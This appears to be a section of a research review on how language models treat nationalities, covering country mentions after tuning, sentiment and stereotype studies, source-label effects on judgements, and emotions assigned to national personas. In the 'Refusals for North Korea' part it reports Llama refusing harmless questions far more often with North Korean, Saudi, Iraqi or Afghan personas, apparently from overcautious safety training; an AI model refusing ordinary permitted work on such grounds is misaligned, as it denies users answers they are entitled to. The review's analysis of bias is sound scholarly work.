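The paper concludes that tuning sharply increases references to both Japan and the United States. The evidence for Japan is strong, since mentions of it rose in all eight pairs. Mentions of the United States rose in four pairs and fell in the other four, and their small average increase disappears once we leave out the replies that named no usable country. Mentions of Britain hardly changed.

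The researchers also followed several OLMo models through post-training. In the 32-billion-parameter OLMo-2, mentions of Japan rose from 61 in the base model to 361 after fine-tuning on example answers, then fell to 221 in the finished assistant. In the smaller OLMo-2-7B, the largest change was in mentions of the United States, which rose from 97 to 520 and then to 566 over the same stages. In both models, most of the shift came from fine-tuning on example answers, but the country that gained most was different.

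The base models' prompt included sample answers that began "I'll choose" and named a country, which could have affected the results. To check, the researchers gave the same prompt to three finished OLMo models, and Japan and the United States remained prominent.

In LocQA, the untuned and tuned versions of each model were given the same three neutral examples, such as "What is 2+2?" Tuning increased the pull toward American answers in every model family. It also made models list more answers per question, and the two increases had a correlation of 0.95. Much of the extra pull may therefore come from tuned models adding an American answer to the local one, which is less harmful than replacing it. Both studies attribute at least part of the leanings they measured to post-training.

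### Frequent mention and good description

A model may mention a country often and still describe it poorly. It could mention Japan in a quarter of its English replies and describe the same tea ceremony every time. CROQ's counts do not measure whether a description is accurate, varied or respectful, so an insult about Japanese work culture would count the same as praise for Japanese food.

Models also seem to be more accurate on topics that English sources cover. *WikiOriginQA* (2026), a test built from Wikipedia articles in several languages, found higher accuracy on questions whose facts came from English articles or had spread into English. GPT-5's answers did not match the expected ones on 79 of 108 questions drawn from Japanese articles. Many of these mismatches involved translation or the spelling of Japanese names in Roman letters, so the figure overstates its factual errors. Questions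 about topics with no English article may also be inherently harder.

Models can describe a place poorly even when they have plenty of source material about it. *Is Your Chatbot a Tourist or a Townie?* (2026) tested how well models represent local places. On social media data, they had trouble with the slang and complicated conversations of dense urban areas, although these areas are heavily documented. The models were better at concrete, physical questions than at questions about relationships and ways of thinking within a community, which matter more for tone.

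## How models describe and judge people by nationality

Besides counting how often models mention a country, researchers have measured how favourably they describe its people. Early studies changed the nationality in a prompt and scored what the model wrote. Later studies kept more of the text the same, and the strictest changed only a label for the author's nationality. None of this work focuses on Britain and America, but some published figures allow a rough comparison between them.

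### Sentiment studies of GPT-2 and ChatGPT

*Nationality Bias in Text Generation* (Venkit, Gautam and colleagues, 2023) tested GPT-2, an early base model from OpenAI, with prompts such as "The French people are" for 193 nationalities. The model wrote 100 stories for each nationality and another 100 from the neutral prompt "The people are". The researchers scored each story from −1 to 1 using VADER, a program that looks words up in a list of positive and negative terms. For comparison, they also scored 50 English-language news articles from or about each country. The table shows six of the ten countries with the most extreme GPT-2 scores.

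| Country | GPT-2 stories | News articles |
|---|---|---|
| France | 0.375 | 0.501 |
| Ireland | 0.315 | 0.389 |
| United Kingdom | 0.287 | 0.102 |
| Libya | −0.701 | 0.076 |
| Sierra Leone | −0.702 | 0.232 |
| South Sudan | −0.728 | 0.169 |

Britain had the fifth most positive stories of any country, and was the only one of the ten that GPT-2 described more positively than the news did. The United States was not in the top five, so its stories scored lower than Britain's. The gap between France and South Sudan was 1.10 in the stories and 0.33 in the news, or about 3.3 times as large in the stories. Choosing the countries with the most extreme model scores inflates this ratio.

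Venkit and colleagues also report an average score of 0.495 for the countries with the most internet users and 0.176 for those with the fewest. The first figure must be wrong or be weighted unusually, because an ordinary average can't exceed the highest country's score of 0.375.

English sentences that begin "The Libyan people are" may often come from war reports, and GPT-2, as a base model, would tend to continue them in that style. Adding one word could change the kind of document the sentence seems to come from. When the researchers put "hopeful" or "hard-working" before the nationality, South Sudan's score rose from −0.728 to 0.170.

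Zhu, Wang and Liu (2024), in *Quite Good, but Not Enough*, tested ChatGPT, which then ran on GPT-3.5. They asked it what stereotypes people have about each of 195 nationalities, what we know about them, and what their strengths and weaknesses are. Asking in English and Chinese at four randomness settings produced 4,680 texts. On a sentiment scale from 0 to 1, the English answers to the second question averaged 0.996, compared with 0.778 for GPT-2's stories. Because almost every text scored near the maximum, the sentiment scores can't distinguish one nationality from another.

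The answers about stereotypes also had positive sentiment, averaging between 0.82 and 0.87. But a program that measures regard (the attitude towards the people described) labelled more than three quarters of the same English answers negative.

To get finer distinctions, Zhu and colleagues had annotators compare the Chinese answers about stereotypes four at a time and pick the friendliest and the most offensive. The answers about African countries tended to be the most offensive, and friendliness rose with a country's income per person, happiness and level of development. ChatGPT's judgements of the Chinese texts agreed with the annotators', but its rankings of the Chinese and English texts were almost uncorrelated. For example, the Chinese texts were friendlier to the United States than the English ones. The question was about stereotypes that other people hold, so an offensive answer could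 be an accurate report of those stereotypes.

*ChatGPT Exhibits Bias Toward Developed Countries Over Developing Ones* (2025), a smaller study in the *Journal of Language and Social Psychology*, asked GPT-3.5 for "any thoughts" about the ten countries with the highest scores on the United Nations' Human Development Index, such as Switzerland and Ireland, and the ten with the lowest, such as Chad and Somalia. Another word-list program scored the tone of the answers from −1 to 1. All 20 countries had positive averages. The average was probably between 0.13 and 0.20 for the highly developed group and between 0.04 and 0.10 for the less developed group. The sample did not include Britain or the United States.

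A polite model may still rank nationalities when it has to choose between them. According to the University of Oxford's *New study finds ChatGPT amplifies global inequalities* (2026), researchers sent ChatGPT 20.3 million queries comparing places. When they asked where people are smarter, almost all low-income countries ranked near the bottom. The United States and Western Europe were among the regions ChatGPT tended to prefer overall. A forced choice can turn a slight preference into a complete ranking, so the rankings don't show how strongly ChatGPT would express such views unprompted. *The high dimensional psychological profile and cultural bias of ChatGPT* (2024) reports that when ChatGPT was asked to imagine playing a trust game with people from 20 countries, its trust did not differ by country.

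### When the scorer reacts to the country's name

A scoring program may give a text about the British a low score because of the word "British" itself, whatever the text says about them. Barriere and Cifuentes's experiment with Moroccan names showed that such effects can be large.

Researchers can measure how much a nationality word itself affects a text's score by changing the word after the model has finished writing. Suppose a model's texts about Americans score 0.74 on average and its texts about the British score 0.70. A researcher replaces "British" with "American" in the British texts, changes nothing else, and scores them again. If the average rises to 0.73, the word's effect on the scorer accounts for 0.03 of the 0.04 gap, and the model's writing accounts for the other 0.01.

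As a simpler check, Venkit and colleagues scored the 193 prompts without the generated text, and VADER gave every one zero. This is good evidence that the nationality words don't affect VADER's scores for longer texts either, because VADER looks words up in a list and a word with no value on the list should add nothing. It would be weaker evidence for a classifier based on a neural network, which might score "Libyan" as neutral in isolation but not next to "government".

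Zhu and colleagues instead hid the names of nationalities before scoring the texts. This removes the most obvious clue, but a mention of Thanksgiving or the Thames still reveals which nationality is being described.

Many newer studies use a language model as the judge, and that model could have its own national preferences. *Poli-Bias* (2026), a test of how models treat the two sides in international conflicts, used Anthropic's Claude. Hiding the countries' names changed Claude's scores only slightly, and a judge from a different model family ranked the tested models consistently with Claude. Because both judges may have learned the same prejudice from similar training text, the study also compared Claude's scores with those of human annotators and found reasonable agreement.

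### When the facts differ between countries

Even a perfect scorer would give a low score to an accurate paragraph about famine. Whether that score shows bias depends on how bias is defined. In *Multi-Test Nation Bias Benchmarking of LLMs with Explicit Unbiased Baselines*, Choi, Choi and Jang (2026) distinguish bias as a departure from reality from bias as a departure from an ideal such as equal treatment, which can occur even when a model's description is accurate. They argue that the first definition is better suited to countries, which do behave differently.

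Comparing highly developed countries with less developed ones can't show bias in the first sense. The Human Development Index combines life expectancy, education and income, so an accurate paragraph about the lowest-ranked countries is likely to mention poverty, and a word-list program is likely to count "poverty" as negative.

The news articles in Venkit and colleagues' study partly test whether a country's real hardships explain the negativity of GPT-2's stories. Articles about South Sudan had higher sentiment scores than articles about Britain, so the country's hardships don't make English-language news about it as negative as GPT-2's stories. The test is limited because newspapers also cover football and business, and articles on those topics are a poor match for a story that begins "The South Sudanese people are".

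A better method is to give the model the same facts for every country. Mahbub, Islam and colleagues (2025), in *From Charts to Fair Narratives*, removed the country names from images of 100 charts and asked six models to summarize each chart and give an opinion on it. The prompt attributed each chart to 60 countries in turn, 20 from each of three income groups. Two other models scored the answers from 1 to 10. Their scores correlated at 0.97, and people checked a sample of 150 answers.

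One chart showed unemployment falling overall, with minor fluctuations. When the prompt said the chart was about Australia, Gemini 1.5 Flash emphasized the fall and portrayed the government favourably. When the prompt said South Sudan, it described the fluctuations as "alarming". Doubts about South Sudan's statistics could justify caution about the chart, but not alarm at minor fluctuations.

The researchers tested all 1,770 possible pairs of countries. If the country made no difference, about 5% of the pairs would differ significantly by chance. The actual share across the six models, which are now old, ranged from 14.6% for Qwen2-VL to 44.5% for GPT-4o-mini. These percentages don't measure the size of the differences. High-income countries generally got more positive descriptions than the others. Hardship can't fully explain this, because the charts were identical.

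Britain and America are both rich, so differences in hardship matter less for this pair, but other factual differences still matter. A paragraph about medical bills might well be more negative about America because of how Americans pay for health care. A comparison should therefore include only subjects on which the facts are similar or the prompt supplies them.

### Names in place of nationality labels

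A company's model will often see an applicant's name but not their nationality. *Obscured but Not Erased* (Pelosio, Batra and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models still apply national stereotypes when they see only names. The researchers started from the nationality questions in BBQ, a benchmark on social stereotypes. In one item, an estate agent is selling two homes, one previously owned by an Indian family and the other by an Iraqi family, and the question is which home is hard to sell because it smells. The researchers changed the owners to "Santhosh's family" and "Hussein's family". The right answer is "unknown" in both versions, because the text gives no evidence either way.

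For questions like this, the bias score is

bias = (1 − accuracy) × (2 × stereotyped answers / all answers that pick someone − 1)

Suppose a model answers "unknown" to 90 of 100 such questions, picks the stereotyped person in 8 and picks the other person in 2. Its accuracy is 0.9, so its bias score is 0.1 × (16/10 − 1), or 6%. If it had picked each person five times, the score would be zero. On the questions with names, the smaller Claude Haiku scored 9% and the larger Claude Sonnet scored 3.5%.

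Replacing the nationalities with names reduced GPT-4o's error rate on the ambiguous questions to 68% of what it had been with explicit nationalities, and GPT-4o-mini's to 76%. Some of the errors may have had nothing to do with nationality, since a model that tends to avoid answering "unknown" will pick one of the two people whatever they are called. The percentages therefore don't measure how much of the prejudice remained.

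Names are a poor way to indicate whether someone is British or American, and a hometown would be clearer. Pelosio and colleagues' British names include Noah and Oliver, which are also very common in the United States. This kind of overlap may be why British and American names had almost the same effect in Barriere and Cifuentes's experiment.

Refusals can also look like bias. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) put names from seven nationality groups into logic problems. With each group's names, 23 of 29 models scored within 4.7 points of their accuracy with the letters X and Y. A small DeepSeek model's accuracy differed by about 21 points between its best and worst groups, mostly because it declined to answer 46% of the problems with Indian names and 87% of those with Japanese names. On the problems it did answer, its accuracy varied by only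 about six points between groups.

Refusals can also hide negative judgements. In *Exploring Changes in Nation Perception with Nationality-Assigned Personas in LLMs* (2024), models took on nationalities and evaluated other nations, and every model favoured Western Europe. GPT-4o declined to respond 6.56% of the time, mostly when the adjectives were negative. Excluding these refusals would make its judgements look more positive than they were.

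### Political views assigned to Americans, Britons and Canadians

*The Hidden Bias* (Löhr, Yuan and Färber, 2025) is one of the few studies to directly compare how models portray Americans and Britons, though it concerns political opinions and not tone. It tested eight models on the Political Compass, an online quiz with an economic scale from left to right and a social scale from libertarian to authoritarian. Each model agreed or disagreed with the quiz's propositions, both as itself and with persona prompts such as "a person from the United States".

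The table shows how far each persona moved the answers on scales from −1 to 1. Positive numbers are shifts to the right on the economic scale and towards authoritarianism on the social one.

| Model | US, economic | UK, economic | Canada, economic | US, social | UK, social | Canada, social |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite | 0.02 | 0.00 | −0.08 | 0.01 | −0.12 | −0.20 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | −0.01 | 0.11 | −0.01 | 0.25 | 0.08 | −0.14 |
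| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.08 | 0.00 | −0.10 | 0.05 | 0.12 | −0.07 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.19 | −0.01 | −0.09 | 0.14 | −0.01 | −0.01 |
| Llama 3.3 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.02 | −0.08 | −0.08 | 0.03 | −0.04 | 0.00 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2 | 0.00 | 0.08 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Average | 0.04 | 0.01 | −0.05 | 0.06 | 0.01 | −0.05 |

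On average, the American persona moved slightly towards the authoritarian right, the Canadian one slightly towards the libertarian left, and the British one hardly at all. But changing one answer shifts the economic score by about 0.08 or 0.10, so the average economic difference between the American and British personas is smaller than the effect of one answer. Even GPT-4.1-mini's difference of 0.20 amounts to only about two answers. The American persona was to the right of the British one in four models, to its left in two, and level with it in the Llama models.

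The models placed Americans to the right of Canadians, which fits a common belief, but the study included no real respondents, so it can't show whether the models exaggerate the difference. All eight models scored well to the left when answering as themselves. GPT-4.1-mini scored −0.83 as itself and still about −0.63 as an American. Löhr and colleagues acknowledge that the Political Compass is not a scientifically validated survey.

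### Advice in six languages

*7 Points to Tsinghua but 10 Points to 清华?* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether advice about countries depends on the language of the question. GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet acted as advisers and scored, three at a time, universities, cities to move to and travel destinations out of ten. In the title's example, GPT-3.5 gave Tsinghua University in Beijing 7 when asked in English and 10 when asked in Chinese. Such favouritism towards places where the language of the question is spoken appeared across the tasks.

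The researchers summarized the results by measuring how far the distribution of scores in each language was from the overall distribution, where 0 means the two are identical. For university advice, GPT-4's figure was lowest in English (0.28) and highest in German (0.42). This measure doesn't show which countries benefited. If a model gave every university two extra points in German, the German figure would be high, but no country would gain an advantage over another.

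Britain and America both use English, so there is no such contrast between them. A researcher could instead ask a model for advice on Oxford and Harvard in both British and American spelling and check whether the gap between the two universities' scores changes.

### The same statement under different labels

In most of the studies above, changing the nationality also changed what the model wrote, so a difference in score could come from the subjects it chose, the facts it recalled or the scorer. Germani and Spitale (2025) avoided this problem in *Source framing triggers systematic bias in large language models* by having models judge finished statements and changing only the stated source.

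Four models first wrote the statements: OpenAI's o3-mini, DeepSeek Reasoner, xAI's Grok 2 and Mistral Large. Each model wrote 50 short paragraphs on the right position to hold on each of 24 topics, such as vaccination mandates, health care systems and Taiwan's sovereignty, for a total of 4,800 statements.

Each model then rated every statement under ten conditions, from 0 (complete disagreement) to 1 (complete agreement), and briefly explained each rating. In one condition, the prompt gave no source. In the others, it attributed the statement to "a person", to a person from the United States, France or China, to an unnamed language model, or to one of the four models by name. With four models and 4,800 statements, this produced 192,000 ratings.

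Copies of a statement are counterfactual pairs that differ only in their country label, so one country's statements can't be ruder or describe worse conditions than another's. This experiment measures the scorer's reaction to a country's name, which is a source of error in the sentiment studies.

When no source was given, the models' average agreement with the statements was above 90%. Attributing the statements to a person from China lowered agreement in all four models. The drop across the whole set of statements was largest in DeepSeek Reasoner, a Chinese model, at 6.18 percentage points. On international politics, agreement fell by 24.43 points for DeepSeek, 14.22 for Grok 2, 4.51 for Mistral (not statistically significant) and 2.64 for o3-mini. On environmental topics, the Chinese label had no visible effect.

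The American label had the most effect on health care, especially for Grok 2. In one case, Grok 2 rated a statement in favour of universal, publicly funded health care at 95% when the author was described as "a person" and at 0% when the author was described as "a person from the USA". The stated reason was that the statement did not fit the American system. On the war in Gaza, the American label lowered agreement by 1.47 points in DeepSeek and 1.78 in Mistral, while the Chinese label raised it by about a point in each.

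Germani and Spitale think the models treat people as if they agree with their own government, and rate a statement lower when it conflicts with that government's position. DeepSeek's explanations support this. It rated its agreement with a statement supporting Taiwan's independence at 85% when the statement came from "a person" and at 0% when it came from "a person from China", explaining that a Chinese person should accept the One-China principle. DeepSeek was supposed to rate its own agreement, but in effect it rated how well the statement fit the speaker. This explains the extreme cases better than general hostility to Chinese people, which should also have lowered ratings on the environment. Germani and Spitale say post-training might also have produced the pattern.

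Agreement was already above 90%, so a label could lower the ratings a great deal but hardly raise them, and the experiment would probably have missed favouritism towards a country. Many of the published drops are also measured from the condition with no source, and mentioning any author can change a rating. For o3-mini, naming "a person" as the author raised agreement by 0.67 points. The effect of describing the author as Chinese is therefore better measured against "a person" than against no source.

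Spitale told the University of Zurich that language models make "useful assistants, but never judges". That claim is stronger than the results support, because most labels changed the average rating very little. But the average can change little even when some individual ratings fall from 95% to zero, and a drop that large would matter to the person being judged.

### An American and British version of the test

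Germani and Spitale had no British label. A researcher could test how a model judges the tone of American and British writers with several hundred short messages, such as thank-you notes, complaints, refusals and reviews. The messages should vary in warmth and politeness so that ratings can rise or fall. They should also contain no clues to the writer's country, such as "colour", "apartment", prices in dollars or any mention of the NHS.

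The model would rate each message from 0 to 100 for qualities such as warmth, politeness and sincerity. It would do so with no source, with "a person", with "a person from the United States" and with "a person from the United Kingdom", each in a separate request so that it never sees two labels together. The main result would be

label effect = average of (rating with American label − rating with British label)

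With 400 messages and a standard deviation of 10 points in the differences, the standard error is 0.5 points, so an effect of 2 points would be clear. Changes in opposite directions cancel out in the average, so the researcher should also report the typical size of a change, regardless of direction, and compare it with how much the ratings change between two runs of the same prompt.

A further experiment could test whether the model penalizes a mismatch between the writer and the writing, as Germani and Spitale's explanation predicts. Each message would appear in American and in British spelling, with each label. The following politeness ratings are invented:

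| | Labelled American | Labelled British |
|---|---|---|
| American spelling | 64 | 61 |
| British spelling | 60 | 65 |

Scores depend more on whether a message's spelling matches its nationality label than on the label itself. Messages average 64.5 when the spelling matches and 60.5 when it doesn't, while the American label averages 62 and the British label 63. This model would give a slightly lower score to an American who writes "colour". In a test with only one spelling, that penalty would look like a preference between nationalities.

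If the ratings are too similar to show a difference, asking the model to choose between two texts may be more sensitive. In *The Judge Who Never Admits*, Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (2026) had models choose the better of two texts, then swapped the texts' labels. They tested labels such as age, ethnicity and date, but not nationality. When one answer to a factual question was dated 1950 and the other 2025, swapping the dates changed how often GPT-4o chose the first answer by 30 percentage points. Its explanations never mentioned the dates. DeepSeek did give nationality as its reason in Germani and Spitale's examples, but researchers can't rely on models to do this and should compare the choices made before and after the swap.

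If the label changes a model's judgment, the change may be correct, since "quite good" is fainter praise in British English than in American English. Reviews with star ratings, like those in Srirag and colleagues' pilot study, could help distinguish knowledge from stereotype. The model would estimate the stars from the text with no label, with the reviewer's true country and with the false one. If the true label brings the estimates closer to the real stars, the model is using nationality as information. If the label moves the estimates without making them more accurate, the model is probably applying a stereotype.

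## The emotions models assign to people by country

To write lines for a British character or console an American user, a model has to infer what that person feels. Kamruzzaman and colleagues ran the largest test of whether this inference depends on nationality. In their opening example, Gemma2 assigned anger to an American and sadness to a Zambian after the same quarrel. The researchers ran the models at default settings, which normally include some randomness, so a second run might have given different answers. The regional totals are better evidence than this single pair of answers.

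### 110 nationality personas

The researchers took 7,665 short descriptions of events from the International Survey on Emotion Antecedents and Reactions (ISEAR), which psychologists carried out decades ago. They prompted four models, all since replaced by newer ones (Gemma2, Llama 3.2, Mistral 7B and GPT-4o-mini), to answer as a person from a particular country and name the main emotion that person would feel in each event. The prompts covered 110 countries, 22 from each of the United Nations' five regional groups. With three wordings of the persona prompt, that makes about 2.5 million questions per model.

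The models assigned shame more often to Asia-Pacific personas, and fear, joy and disappointment more often to African ones. They assigned more embarrassment and regret to Western European personas, and more frustration and disgust to Eastern European ones. Some associations varied by model; for example, Llama linked frustration to Latin America, while Mistral linked it to Eastern Europe.

The study included a British persona but reported its answers only as part of regional totals. The UN's "Western European and Other States" group includes both the United Kingdom and the United States, along with Australia and New Zealand. The embarrassment could therefore come mostly from the British persona, as the stereotype suggests, or mostly from the American one.

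Regional differences were statistically significant in all but 20 of the paper's 400 tests. With roughly 150,000 usable answers per region, though, even a gap between 10.0% and 10.3% would be significant, so a significant result doesn't show that a difference is large. The 20 exceptions are more informative. In Gemma, for example, the amount of shame did not differ significantly between Asia-Pacific and African personas. With so many answers, that means the two amounts were nearly equal, so "shame for Asia" is an incomplete description of Gemma's answers.

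The wording of the prompts also encourages stereotypes. One includes the instruction that it is critical to answer while "staying true to the characteristics and attributes of this role", but the only attribute it supplies is a nationality. To follow this instruction, a model has to let the nationality affect its answer. The results therefore show how models portray a nationality when instructed to do so.

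Some of the models' explanations resembled textbook descriptions of a culture. For a heated discussion with a spouse about a new house, Llama assigned shame to its Chinese persona, with an explanation based on Confucian values of family unity. It assigned frustration to its Indian persona, with the explanation that such discussions were to be expected in India. It assigned anxiety to its American persona because the argument might damage the relationship, and that explanation did not mention American culture.

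The published version of the study compares the models' answers for ten countries, including the United States but not Britain, with the psychologist Geert Hofstede's scores, which rate countries on traits such as how readily people accept hierarchy. Kamruzzaman and colleagues found that Gemma assigned more shame and fear to personas from hierarchical countries such as Russia, China and India, and more joy and relief to American and Norwegian personas. Llama assigned less anxiety to countries that score high on avoiding uncertainty, the opposite of what was expected. A match with Hofstede's scores is weak evidence that a model reflects what people feel, because the scores don't measure how often anyone feels shame, and the model may have learned his framework from the many texts that teach it.

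### Refusals for North Korea

GPT-4o-mini never refused to answer, and Gemma and Mistral almost never did. Llama refused 6.0% of the questions for Asia-Pacific personas and between 3.3% and 3.8% for the other regions.

Four countries account for nearly all of that difference. Llama refused 27.1% of the questions with a North Korean persona, 14.8% with a Saudi persona, and just over 9% each with Iraqi and Afghan personas. Its refusal rate for the other 18 Asia-Pacific countries together was 3.9%. The questions it refused with the North Korean persona included some about harmless events, such as getting into a crowded bus and a father's return home after a long illness. Kamruzzaman and colleagues suggest that overcautious safety training may be the cause. If so, the training made Llama more likely to refuse because of the country's name, since the same events led to far fewer refusals with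 other personas.

### Who answered the survey

ISEAR is also the study's source of human answers. Scherer (1997), in *Profiles of Emotion-antecedent Appraisal*, reports that the project dates from 1984 and collected answers from 2,921 people in 37 countries. The University of Geneva's *Research Material* says the respondents were students and dates the work to the 1990s. Most of them must now be in their fifties or older. The American answers came from the University of California, Berkeley. No British university contributed British answers, and the one collaborator based in Britain, Catherine Peng at Oxford, gathered the data from China.

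The ISEAR survey asked each student to recall one occasion each of joy, fear, anger, sadness, disgust, shame and guilt. Each country therefore has about as many reports of shame as of any other emotion, however often people there feel it. This leaves the regional patterns without a human baseline, so the survey can't be used to judge whether models assign too much shame to Asians.

The design also affects which answers count as correct. Each event is labeled with the emotion the student was asked about, but it may have caused others too. One Chinese student, as an example of guilt, described kicking a classroom chair to express anger. Most readers would probably answer "anger", which wouldn't match the label. Other entries state the emotion outright. In a sample on Hugging Face, a site that hosts datasets, a left-handed student describes smearing ink in a notebook and ends with "I was ashamed."

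A few entries describe no event. Turdubaeva and Lee (2026), in *Dual Perspectives in Emotion Attribution*, removed 192 entries such as "Blank" and "The same as in shame" before using the survey. Kamruzzaman and colleagues kept all but one of the 7,666 entries, so they must have asked models to assign emotions to entries such as "No response". These entries are only 2.5% of the total and would matter mainly if most of them came from a few countries.

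### The comparison with 16 countries

To compare the models with people, Kamruzzaman and colleagues limited the models to the survey's seven emotions. They used the 16 countries whose answers exist in English and counted how often the model's answer matched the label. The table gives the percentage of matches for five countries, averaged over the four models.

| Country | Joy | Fear | Anger | Sadness | Disgust | Shame | Guilt |
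|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 95 | 73 | 65 | 87 | 41 | 20 | 79 |
| Australia | 85 | 67 | 46 | 92 | 46 | 20 | 87 |
| Sweden | 94 | 70 | 33 | 76 | 49 | 21 | 62 |
| China | 93 | 59 | 36 | 75 | 41 | 34 | 47 |
| Malawi | 97 | 73 | 66 | 89 | 53 | 65 | 78 |

Scores for joy were above 90% in 13 of the 16 countries. Joy is the only positive emotion of the seven, so a model that can tell good news from bad will nearly always identify it correctly.

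The paper's figures don't support its conclusion that models also handle sadness reliably. The figures are hit rates, the share of sad events that a model called sad, so a model that called everything sad would score 100%. Turdubaeva and Lee also report precision, the share of a model's "sadness" answers that were right. Mistral identified 95% of their sad events, but its precision was only 39%. Since a seventh of their events were sad, Mistral must have answered "sadness" about 35% of the time, compared with about 23% for GPT-4o.

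Kamruzzaman and colleagues publish F-scores, which should penalize this kind of overuse. But their F-scores are what the formula gives when precision is fixed at 1. For American anger,

F = 2 × 1 × 0.65 / (1 + 0.65) = 0.79

which is the published figure. The F-scores therefore contain no information beyond the hit rates.

Llama may also have answered "guilt" too often with an Australian persona. That would explain why it matched 92% of Australian guilt but only 48% of joy, and did badly on fear, anger, disgust and shame. The other models for which the paper gives separate figures matched at least 95% of Australian joy.

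The anger figures are also unstable. In Kamruzzaman and colleagues' study, Mistral matched an average of 69% of anger events across the 13 countries with separate figures. In Turdubaeva and Lee's study, the same version matched 39%, using events from the same survey. The two teams used different settings and handled answers outside the list differently, and such choices apparently change the anger figures by about as much as the gap between Sweden and the United States.

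### Separating the persona from the event

The figure is 33% for Swedish anger and 65% for American anger, and all four models show the gap. The models could understand angry Americans better than angry Swedes, but the gap could also come from the events, because the models read events written by Swedes under the Swedish persona and events written by Americans under the American one. The Swedish students may have described milder or more ambiguous occasions.

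Turdubaeva and Lee separated the two. They drew 350 events from each of 15 countries, 50 per emotion, and had six models read all 5,250 events with all 15 personas. These are the percentages of matches for GPT-4o:

| Events written in | Persona from the same country | American persona | Average of all 15 personas |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | 67 | 65 | 62 |
| Zambia | 68 | 70 | 69 |
| Sweden | 70 | 68 | 69 |
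| United States | 72 | 72 | 73 |
| Australia | 74 | 74 | 73 |
| Malawi | 80 | 80 | 80 |
| Austria | 81 | 81 | 80 |

Changing the persona makes little difference to accuracy. Averaged over all the events, GPT-4o's accuracy ranged only from 72% to 75% between personas, but from 62% to 80% between the countries where the events came from. On American events, it was no more accurate with an American persona than with an Australian one, and slightly less accurate than with a Bulgarian one.

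When we average the published figures over the 15 countries, a persona from the same country as the event raises accuracy by 1.3 percentage points in Claude 3.5 Sonnet and by less than a point in the other five models. China is the main possible exception. On Chinese events, four models were two to five points more accurate with a Chinese persona than with the average persona, but the other two were less accurate. With 350 events, five points is about 17 answers.

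Telling the model where the writer came from did not help either. Turdubaeva and Lee publish this test only for DeepSeek, where the average for each country's events changed by no more than a point.

A model can be about equally accurate with different personas and still give different answers. Given a Chinese student's report of failing an exam because of laziness, GPT-4o answered "guilt" with an American persona and "shame" with a Bulgarian one. Turdubaeva and Lee also report that models answered "shame" more often with Chinese personas. A shift from "guilt" to "shame" produces more matches on shame events and fewer on guilt events, and overall accuracy hardly changes. Such a shift could explain part of the difference between Malawi and the United States on shame.

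Neither study reports a run without a persona. We therefore know roughly how the model's answers change when its persona switches from Swedish to American, but not whether either persona is more accurate than the model's ordinary answer.

### Six countries answer the same questions

Belay, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) built *CULEMO*, a benchmark that avoids several of these problems. They wrote 400 questions about how one would feel in a given situation, such as leaving a restaurant without tipping the waiter, and kept emotion words out of them. At least five people from each of six countries answered every question, choosing from joy, fear, sadness, anger, guilt and neutral. Each country's majority answer became its label for that question. The countries are the United States, the United Arab Emirates, Germany, Ethiopia, India and Mexico, so Britain is again missing.

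Everyone responded to the same situations, so the labels can show real differences between countries. Germany and India had the same label for only 29% of the questions, and the most similar pairs of countries agreed on only 55%. In the waiter situation, the American label was "guilt" and the German label was "neutral".

Some of the disagreement may come from how people used the scale. The German label was "neutral" for 87% of the questions, compared with 50.5% for the American label. Germans may be that calm about such things, or the German annotators may have reserved the other labels for strong feelings. A program that always answered "neutral" would match 87% of the German labels, while the best tested model matched 72%. The German scores therefore depend heavily on how often a model answers "neutral".

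CULEMO also includes a run with no country in the prompt, which the two ISEAR studies lack. In the other condition, the prompt began with a sentence such as "You live in Germany". The table shows the percentage of GPT-4's answers that matched each country's labels.

| Labels from | English, no country named | English, country named | Local language, country named |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 58 | 60 | – |
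| Mexico | 63 | 64 | 65 |
| United Arab Emirates | 55 | 55 | 48 |
| Ethiopia | 48 | 54 | 29 |
| Germany | 46 | 51 | 50 |
| India | 37 | 40 | 40 |

When the prompt named no country, GPT-4's answers in English matched the Mexican labels better than the American ones. The same was true of both Claude models and Gemini, so the American default in spelling does not seem to carry over to emotions in any simple way. But five of the six open models for which there are figures matched the American labels better.

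According to the paper, naming the country improves the predictions. The four proprietary models did improve, by an average of 1.5 to 4 percentage points across the six countries. The open models ranged from a gain of one point to a loss of 13 points, the latter in the small Llama 3.2. Naming the United States never changed a model's match with American labels by more than four points.

Switching to the local language mainly tested how well a model handles that language. GPT-4 lost 25 points in Amharic, and Ministral 8B fell from 61% in English to 6% in Arabic, far below random guessing. Gemini 1.5 barely changed in any language. The paper's text reports a 21-point gain for GPT-4 in Hindi when the prompt named India, but its tables, which are probably more reliable, show a one-point fall.

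The published examples suggest that GPT-4 adjusted its answers too little to the country. In six of the seven, it gave the same answer for all six countries, although people in those countries gave different answers. For example, it assigned guilt over the missing tip to people in every country, including Germany. In the seventh, about someone who joins a meeting ten minutes late, it answered "neutral" for the United States and "anger" for the other five countries, but the American label was also "anger". Kamruzzaman and colleagues instructed models to stay in character, which may produce more variation than only stating where someone lives.

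### How closely the assigned emotions match people's

Models are generally fairly good at working out what someone felt from a description of what happened. In an experiment cited by Scherer, people read full first-person accounts of emotional events and identified the emotion 65% to 70% of the time. GPT-4o matched 74% of the ISEAR labels from much shorter descriptions. The comparison is rough, because the human judges read different events and may have had more emotions to choose from. But it means that a score of 65% on American anger does not by itself show that a model misunderstands Americans.

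Models are much worse at using nationality. If a persona contained useful knowledge about how Swedes or Zambians feel, it should improve the model's match with them, but in the ISEAR data it hardly does. The personas do change some answers, often in line with stereotypes, as one would expect if the models were applying the stereotype and learning little from it about the person. A true but slight national tendency could produce the same result, since it would affect the answers for only a few of the 350 events. The CULEMO labels show that national differences exist, at least in how people answer such questions, and that models capture only a small part of them.

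We can't tell from this evidence whether models exaggerate emotional differences between Americans and Britons. Kamruzzaman and colleagues ran American and British personas on the same events and published their code and dataset, so getting the models' answers should take little new work. For human answers, researchers could ask British people the 400 CULEMO questions, which already exist in English. Ideally, they would also recruit new American annotators at the same time and give both groups the same instructions about when to choose "neutral".

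## One assistant's tone in twenty languages

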